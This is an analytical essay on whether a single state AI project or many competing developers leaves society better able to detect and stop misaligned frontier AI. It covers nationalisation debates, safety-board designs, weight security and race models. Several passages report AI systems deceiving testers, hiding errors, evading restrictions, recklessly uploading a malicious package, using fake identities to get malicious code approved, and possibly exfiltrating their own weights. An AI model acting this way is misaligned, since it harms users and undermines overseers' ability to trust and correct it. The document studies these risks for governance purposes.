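# Centralised or diffuse development of frontier AI: which leaves society better able to detect and stop misaligned systems?

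## What do centralised and diffuse development mean, and what is resilience to misalignment?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. As of December 2026, a handful of private companies build them. Some people favour centralised development, in which a single project takes over this work, usually run or closely directed by a state or a group of allied states. Others prefer diffuse development, in which several independent developers compete and people outside them use their models widely. The two camps disagree about national security, economic growth and political power, and also about which arrangement makes it more likely that someone will notice a misaligned system in time and stop it.

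### Misalignment, open and concealed

A misaligned system pursues goals or follows constraints that its developers did not intend. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person intends harm and the system does what they ask.

A case from 2026 shows what misalignment can look like. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic found two habits behind the incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet, which the company calls biased reasoning, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which the company calls recklessness. An excessive drive to finish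 a task is enough to produce both habits, even in a model with no long-term plan.

Strangers can at least come across a package in a public repository, but in other failures the model tries to keep people from finding out. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, including models that hid errors, as The Irish Times reported in *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Some of the company's systems had coordinated, concealed information or bypassed restrictions during testing, according to AP's *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026). In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* described a model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The extreme form is "scheming", a word that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and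 colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses for systems that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals.

Concealment makes misalignment hard to detect because it makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a model is sound. More testing and use reveal more faults in a model that fails openly. But if a model may be behaving well because someone is testing it, a good result is almost as likely to come from a deceptive model as from a sound one. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that sound models always pass its tests. If the tests catch an unhidden fault 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model hides its fault and the tests catch it only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little. No one can tell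 from the disclosed incidents which of these situations is the real one, because in every disclosed incident the concealment failed.

### Who builds, and who can look

How many projects build frontier AI is a separate question from how many people outside those projects can use and examine the result, though people on both sides often merge the two.

Frontier AI development can range from one state project, through a joint project of allied states and a few competing companies, to a large field of developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging Western projects into one, the form of centralisation that policy people discuss most. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive work.) China would presumably keep its own developers, so at least two projects would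 remain even if the merger fully succeeded. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power, and finds the effect on security against theft unclear. Its best guess, held very loosely, is that centralising would do net harm because it concentrates power. Forethought also lists an effect directly relevant to misalignment, which is that a single project leaves fewer independent actors with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

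Access to a model also ranges from narrow to wide. The narrowest is internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. A developer can also let in selected outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic let partners such as AWS, Apple, Google and Microsoft use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work but did not give the public access, according to *When AI Learns to Deceive and Cover Its Tracks* (2026), a commentary on the model's safety documentation. Public deployment lets anyone who pays put questions to the model through a product or an interface, but the model stays on machines that the developer controls. Open weights give the widest access. The developer posts the numbers that make up the trained model, called weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model.

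Each step up this scale widens access to using a model and access to inspecting it by different amounts. Paying users see a model's answers, while people with the weights can also study its internal workings and retrain it. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through apps and a paid interface on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights arrived. That goes a bit far, since outsiders could have put test questions to the model through the paid interface, though they could not have examined its internal workings.

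Even the weights don't show how a model came to be the way it is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data required by the formal definition of open source. Someone who suspects that training introduced a flaw has the finished model but no record of how it was made.

In practice, a project's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained one national model on public supercomputers, then released the weights, data and training code. This single public project gives outsiders nearly full access, though its model is far from the frontier. Forethought suggests a commercial version, in which a central project would let many companies fine-tune its models (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell access.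 Mythos Preview is the opposite case, a private company's best model in a competitive market, closed to the public. Amazon changed position within half a year, shutting its AGI lab in July 2026 and then releasing the weights of a model named Ergo on 1 December, which surprised both speakers in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026).

Still, the number of developers does affect outsiders' access to frontier AI. A lone project has no rival forcing it to sell its best systems, and Forethought points out that its openness would then depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than a commercial need. Stix and colleagues think competition can also reduce access. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its owner when used internally than when sold, so companies in a race may offer less to outsiders. If both are right, the number of developers is a weaker guide to access than either camp tends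 to assume.

### What resilience requires

Societal resilience is society's ability to detect a harmful AI system, to limit and stop the harm, and to recover.

Detecting a misaligned system requires people who can recognise misalignment and who have access to the system or the traces it leaves. They also need a reason to look and somewhere to report what they find. They need not work for the developer. For example, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation found agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online.

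Stopping a system requires control over the machines that run it, the authority to shut it off, and the will to give up something useful. Open weights take much of that control away from the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse and disrupt it, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, cut off particular users, or withdraw the model. After an open release it loses those options permanently, because copies run on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI was writing about misuse by people, but a developer would use the same controls against a misaligned model. If Moonshot discovered a hidden flaw in Kimi K3.1 Pro tomorrow, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but it could not recall the existing copies. The weakness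 of a closed model is that outsiders who find a fault cannot shut it down themselves and must persuade the company or a government to act.

Recovery depends mostly on preparation. In a case like the PyPI upload, if users had installed the package, someone would have to find and clean every affected machine and replace any exposed passwords. On a larger scale, hospitals, banks and ministries would need ways to keep running without the faulty model. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies and governments write joint emergency procedures in advance for threats that get past the ordinary safeguards. Recovery would be harder still if a misaligned model had already helped to build its successor, because switching off the old model would leave the new one running.

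An arrangement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Open weights let more people search for faults, but nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. A single closed project might be able to halt everything with one order, but only if one of its few insiders had noticed a problem.

### The position in December 2026

No state runs a leading frontier project, although proposals for one exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all private companies, make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. In Mozilla's 1 September snapshot of a widely used index, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four.

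*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, dated 3 December, of how far open models trail proprietary ones. It takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the proprietary models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. It had grown by 29 days on 3 December because no better open model had come out, so the same model can correctly be described as two or three months behind, depending on the date of measurement.

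Other measurements give longer lags in some fields. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own dated list in *Open-weight models*, and the group's cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared one Chinese open model with earlier closed ones in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
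|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
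| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |

These figures don't form a clean trend, because the tests differ. AISI's July result was a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured on cybersecurity through most of 2025. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A fair reading of all the figures is a gap of three to seven months.

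Raschka measures how far open models lag from the closed model's public release, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, an open model three months behind the public frontier is five months behind the real one. Anyone who examines open weights is therefore studying an older and weaker system than the one that most needs examining, and their findings apply to the newer system only to the extent that it shares the same faults. AISI, however, treats the delay as useful preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities reach everyone without the same safeguards.

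Economic pressures are concentrating frontier AI development in fewer companies. About a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and their share is rising, the analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He explained that the two companies can outbid everyone else. Capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Training also creates economies of scale, because a developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its customers. The forecast in the title rests partly on contracts that the companies have only begun to sign, but the two men could not settle on any force that would counter the trend.

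Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, could strengthen it. Stix and colleagues expect a winner-takes-all dynamic, because the company with the best model also gets the best research staff, in the form of copies of that model. People disagree about how close this is. In a September interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month, but he allowed that part of the rise might come from researchers switching from another OpenAI product.

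Cheap open models work against concentration. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" threatened by open models that can do much of the same coding work at a fraction of the cost, which might turn AI models into a commodity with thin profits. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing twice as much text per day as OpenAI's paid interface had handled in March, although the comparison favours Fireworks because its figure is months newer. Firms that sell chips and computing time, such as Nvidia and Amazon, have their own reasons to want models cheap and plentiful. These pressures increase the supply of models a few months behind the frontier but don't add a developer at the frontier itself. That supply depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Ergo came with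 a licence that claims a share of its users' revenue, and Lambert did not know whether such licences were working for the companies that use them.

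## What is the case for a single state project?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that brought the idea of a state AGI project to a wide audience. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed its own programme, and that the government would then commit to one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended such a project in its 2024 report, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

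The Commission wanted a single project in order to beat China. A project meant to catch misaligned systems needs to be more cautious, and the two aims conflict whenever a test gives a worrying result.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

State control of frontier AI became an issue in Washington about when Aschenbrenner said it would. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which had supplied Claude for classified work but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the underlying dispute was over whether the developer or the state decides which uses are safe. It also argues that Anthropic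 then conceded the main premise of state control by withholding Mythos from the public, because it accepted that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products.

By June the argument was about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest to profit. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned against nationalisation (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

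None of these proposals would create a single project. A state that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would still have two competing developers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and proposes converting the two companies into democratically controlled national labs if they fail financially, but that plan also involves more than one lab.

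The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for outright nationalisation on grounds closer to safety. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Much of his evidence comes from the companies' own employees. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and another employee resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman also objects that a bill drafted by Anthropic would let a model kill up to 50 people before regulators could block it. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't permit harm below it. His more serious complaint is that outsiders can't see into the laboratories and can't tell whether the people inside are building an extinction machine or running a fraud. Nationalisation could easily make that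 worse, because a state project would probably classify much of its work.

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright state ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He argues that markets let rival firms try different ideas and find out which ones work, whereas under state control officials would choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He would handle the dangers of AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

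His argument is only half convincing when applied to misalignment. Nobody knows which method of aligning AI will work, so it is valuable for several developers to try different methods. But customers can't easily tell whether a model conceals its goals, so the market is a much better test of usefulness than of alignment. Many people who want a single project for safety reasons would also see slower innovation as a benefit.

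### How one project might catch what several would miss

The safety argument starts with competition between developers, because any developer that pauses to investigate a suspicious result falls behind the others. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed for this by letting the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. A single project could set one pace and one set of limits, and no domestic rival would gain by ignoring them. How much more time this would leave for such investigations depends largely on competition from China.

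The project could then assign its staff and computing power to the most important work. Safety researchers at competing companies mostly can't examine one another's unreleased systems. A merged staff could all study the same model, using computing power that separate companies would have spent on training nearly identical ones. But a single staff may settle on one method and overlook problems that method can't detect, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team.

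This work loses much of its value if somebody steals the model, because the project could not withdraw the stolen copy if it later found the model was misaligned. An open release has the same problem. So the project also has to guard the weights, and supporters expect a state to do this better than a company.

Finally, someone has to know about every dangerous training run, including those outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might be enough to achieve this within the United States. The government could compel companies to accept its contracts and could control the supply of computing resources, so that nobody outside the project had enough for a frontier run. Companies would remain nominally private. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

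Monitoring is much harder abroad. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but no physical trace in a data centre distinguishes a permitted computation from a banned one. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a parallel research effort, at a national laboratory, on chips that enforce agreed limits themselves. According to one proposal she cites, convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Until something like that exists, "every dangerous training run" can include only those within the American government's reach.

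### A safety design for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to run a government project safely if one is created, without taking a position on whether centralisation is wise. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She announces four guiding principles but sets out only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. That plan should include how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other states' sovereignty. If that proves impossible, she would have the project fall back on diplomacy.

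The project would first assess how difficult alignment is, because it may not be able to rely on trial and error. Losing control of a system smarter than its makers could be irreversible, so the project needs to know beforehand whether it is on course to succeed. She proposes tracking particular faults as models grow, such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for) and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards through conversation. Difficulty removing these faults would be evidence that alignment is hard, while a remedy that keeps working reliably on larger models would be evidence that it is easier. The project would define measures for each fault and re-estimate its chance of success as capabilities advance.

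These measures could improve for the wrong reason, since a model that gets better at deceiving its testers will produce fewer recorded deceptions. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this problem, warning that hasty patches to bad behaviour can reinforce it and that models may deliberately underperform in tests. She proposes an internal audit team, modelled partly on a group at Anthropic that tries to make the company's own alignment methods fail. This seems a better source of evidence than the fault counts because it tests the methods as well as the model.

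A halt would usually begin with a report. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. They would also report each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's policy used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. A model's abilities would require a report well before they required a halt, so the project would have some warning.

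Some abilities would serve as tripwires. If a model reached one, the project would stop development until it had effective protections in place. Hastings-Woodhouse criticises existing tests for mostly measuring tasks that fall far short of catastrophe. She wants expensive tests of whether a model could cause large-scale damage. If the project found that it couldn't develop a mature science of such tests in time, she would consider that grounds for a pause too.

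People could also stop the work directly. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to a single duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model during the posting, so the model couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the project's Board and a senior official within several more hours, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any Toyota production worker can pull to stop the line. She accepts that a saboteur could also halt a run, but thinks the need for senior approval after the first hour limits the damage. The President could order a halt too. For security, the data centre would have no outside network connection, so the President would also have to go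 through the duty officer.

The most demanding part of the design requires no alarm at all. The project would stop by default at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before the main training run begins
2. after that run, before further training for particular skills and for safety
3. before the project uses the model internally, for instance to speed up research
4. before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power

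At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that continuing is safe enough, and a supermajority of the Board would have to accept it. The burden of proof is similar to that in nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The Board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The Board would therefore have more power than one of its main models, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but can decline.

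Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a system much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that pauses would probably be necessary and that following her rules would delay AGI. A government that had founded the project to beat China would have to accept this, perhaps for years. She also wants a hard limit on how far AI systems may accelerate the project's research, because a thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times as many hours of human review. The main doubt about the design is whether any leadership would keep to that limit while receiving intelligence that a rival was catching up. She partly anticipates this by separating the people who assess foreign progress from those who build the system, so that the builders can't exaggerate the threat in order to go faster.

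Most of these safeguards, including audits, expert boards, protected channels for dissent and mandatory safety cases, would work just as well in several separate companies. In September 2026 Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can presumably ignore them.

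Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would give the government binding power to block dangerous models while leaving developers separate. Under the strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. These powers would provide much of the pace-setting and monitoring that people want from a single project. But Congress hasn't passed any of the bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

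The one advantage that Hastings-Woodhouse specifically credits to a government-controlled project is a single set of pause thresholds that no competitor has a reason to undermine. Regulation would struggle to reproduce this, because a regulator can impose the same thresholds on five companies, but each still gains by interpreting them in its own favour.

### What changes when several projects become one

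Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in their Forethought analysis of a Western merger, reduce the choice to three variables: racing, concentration of power, and information security. Their reasoning on racing is less favourable to a merger than the safety argument above. A merger would reduce competition among Western companies, but it would also reduce the benefits of competition, such as the incentive to scrutinise a rival's systems or to publish safety research in order to look responsible. China might also speed up in response. On concentration of power, they point out that a merger would also tie the project more closely to the government.

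They tentatively oppose a merger because it would concentrate power, and they doubt that centralising would significantly reduce the risk of AI taking control. They add that how good a single project is, or how well rival projects are governed, probably matters more than whether there is one project or several. A single project that only trained base models and tested their safety, leaving the rest to companies, might not differ much in practice from rival projects that needed a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models.

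Hadshar and Davidson say what would change their minds about a single project. They assumed that regulation could restrain racing between Western companies, but as of December 2026 the United States has a nonbinding accord and three unpassed bills, which give that assumption little support so far. They would also reconsider if somebody designed a single project with dependable limits on its power, but they had seen no convincing design. The Board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design is at best a partial answer, because her paper leaves concentrated power out of scope. Evidence that China lacked the computing power to respond would favour a merger, as would evidence that only a centralised project could keep its model weights secure.

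They also concede that a good single project might be politically attainable when every attainable version of several projects is bad. But they suspect that where a good single project is attainable, a good version of several projects usually is too, because both depend on the same government doing its job well. This is a strong point against comparing an ideal state project with the regulation that exists today.

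Their remaining doubt is how to trade one risk against another, and this probably explains much of their disagreement with supporters of a single project. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and say they haven't modelled the trade-off. In a rough model, let *m* be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe with several projects, *r* the fraction of that risk a merger would remove, and *c* the extra chance of permanent dictatorship it would add. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a merger is worthwhile when *m* × *r* is greater than *c*.

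Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 4% and that a merger would remove a quarter of the misalignment risk. Someone who puts *m* at 8% would expect the merger to reduce that risk by 2 percentage points, which is less than *c*, and should oppose it. Someone who puts *m* at 40% would expect a reduction of 10 points and should support it. But if the merger would remove only a twentieth of the risk, the second person would also expect a reduction of just 2 points and should oppose it. Even someone very worried about misalignment should therefore support a single project only if they also believe the merger would remove a substantial part of the risk, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

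### Protecting the weights

A state seems to have its clearest advantage in information security. A report from the research organisation RAND, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models' weights. The same defences also matter for misalignment. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the possibility that a sufficiently powerful system would copy its own weights out of the developer's machines, even before training was complete. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks makes it harder for either spies or the model to get the weights out.

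Hadshar and Davidson begin with attack surface, the points where an attacker might get in. Three companies have three security systems, and a failure in any one of them can release a dangerous model. A single project has one system to defend, probably fewer models to guard, a larger budget, and access to the government's best protection. But every employee and building is also a possible way in, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could be more exposed than they were.

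A single project would also be a more valuable target, since it would hold the country's best model, and rival governments would see it as a bid for supremacy. They would put more effort into attacking it, and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. They might also try to stop the project as well as steal from it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans in case a nuclear-armed adversary threatens military action to do so, and notes that rivals might try espionage and cyberattacks first.

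Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A merged project with the same defences and the same attackers has a 10% chance. So the merger improves security unless the extra attention it draws from attackers makes a successful theft about 2.7 times as likely, and better defences would widen that margin. But thefts are often not independent. If all three companies rely on the same cloud provider, one flaw could expose them together. The chance of at least one theft would then be closer to 10% than the 27% above suggests, and merging would reduce the risk by less. Anyone who did steal from the merged project might also get a more capable model than any of the three companies would have had.

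Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to be better at limiting the number of actors who hold dangerous models than at stopping China from stealing them. If a merger makes models harder to steal but more tempting targets, it should keep out criminal groups and smaller states, which lack the means to overcome stronger defences. China has the means, and the merger would give it more reason to use them.

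They also see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several projects, either by protecting them itself or by making strict security a condition of doing business. Companies would have a powerful incentive to comply because so much money is at stake. They admit that they aren't security experts. A critic could fairly answer that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that each additional project adds people who could leak. But these risks are a reason to try strict common standards before a merger, and nobody has yet shown that such standards would fail.

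### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some people argue that a single project is coming anyway, so it is better to build a good version early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow if centralisation were certain. They don't think it is, and they respond to three arguments to the contrary.

Economies of scale are the most familiar reason. Training runs keep getting more expensive, and eventually perhaps only one developer will be able to afford them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. If revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second developer can take half the market and still cover its costs. As a crude check, Dylan Patel's figures put Anthropic's best revenue from a megawatt of computing capacity at more than three times the cost of that capacity. That leaves out salaries and other expenses, but it suggests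 the market has room for more than one company. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

Recursive self-improvement is a more worrying route to centralised power. A developer that automated AI research might pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it, even if the state never decided to centralise development. Hadshar and Davidson would require the leading developer to accept outside oversight, offer cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. They believe such measures could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well. That would be difficult, because a developer close to a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to resist them.

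No developer seemed to have such a lead early in 2026. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, American developers were displacing one another at the top of the rankings within weeks, sometimes days. If a government seized the leading company under those conditions, a competitor might soon overtake it. But the rankings cover only released models, so they would not show a lead that a company had in unreleased ones.

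The third reason is national security, and the events of 2026 have tested it. In early June Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily share models with advanced cyber abilities. It required no licence, and developers who took part gave the government access 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the text would get in the way of America's lead. The government then tightened control informally. It had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 temporarily restricted after Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials that users might bypass the model's safeguards. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet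 when the September accord came out, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The state gained a great deal of authority over frontier AI within a year without taking over or merging any developers. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's earlier argument that a government could involve itself deeply through contracts and partnerships. The Cairo Review predicts that this authority will keep growing in stages. The government first monitors developers through mandatory reports and evaluations, then requires its permission for some training and releases, then brings the companies' work into classified military and intelligence programmes. It would seize the companies only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, partly because seizure would raise questions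 of compensation, liability and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

China is a useful comparison because its government could take over its AI companies far more easily, but hasn't. According to the journal, Beijing steers the companies through procurement, allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, and fears that a takeover would drive out the engineers who make them valuable.

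Evidence from a year without a catastrophe can't show what would happen after one. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington further towards state control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It regards Mythos as an early case of the first. A government takeover would probably be rushed, and a crisis might not allow time for the safeguards in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Her Board, for example, needs an act of Congress before it can refuse anything.

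## Would a single project have more time to find and fix problems?

When a developer's staff see a new model do something suspicious, they need time to reproduce the behaviour, find out which part of training produced it, retrain the model and test it again. Outside reviewers then need weeks more. If all this took three months, for example, a leading company could easily lose its lead, since American developers were overtaking one another within weeks in early 2026.

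Safety research also needs time at each level of capability. A race gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a stronger one arrives, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the resulting gap in knowledge carries over to every later generation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying. He thinks that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

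### A model of the race

The standard formal argument for fewer developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

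A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

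The reasoning is easiest to follow when everyone's skill is public. Suppose the runner-up trails the leader by *Δ*. To overtake, it must choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, or to full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With enmity (*e*) at 1 and a lead (*Δ*) of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

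If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own skill and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones.

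For *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Skills unknown | Each team knows its own | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

More enmity never makes the outcome safer, and more teams usually make it less safe. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a special case and recommend encouraging groups to merge.

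The model is less encouraging about a Western merger than that advice suggests. If there are three Western companies and one Chinese developer, with public skills and enmity at 1, merging the three companies lowers the risk from 61% to 42%. Two teams remain because the Chinese developer is still in the race. A merger might also increase enmity. If four moderately hostile companies became two bitterly opposed national projects, the risk would rise slightly, from 39% to 42%. However, a merged project that pooled its talent and chips might have a longer lead, which allows more safety when skills are public.

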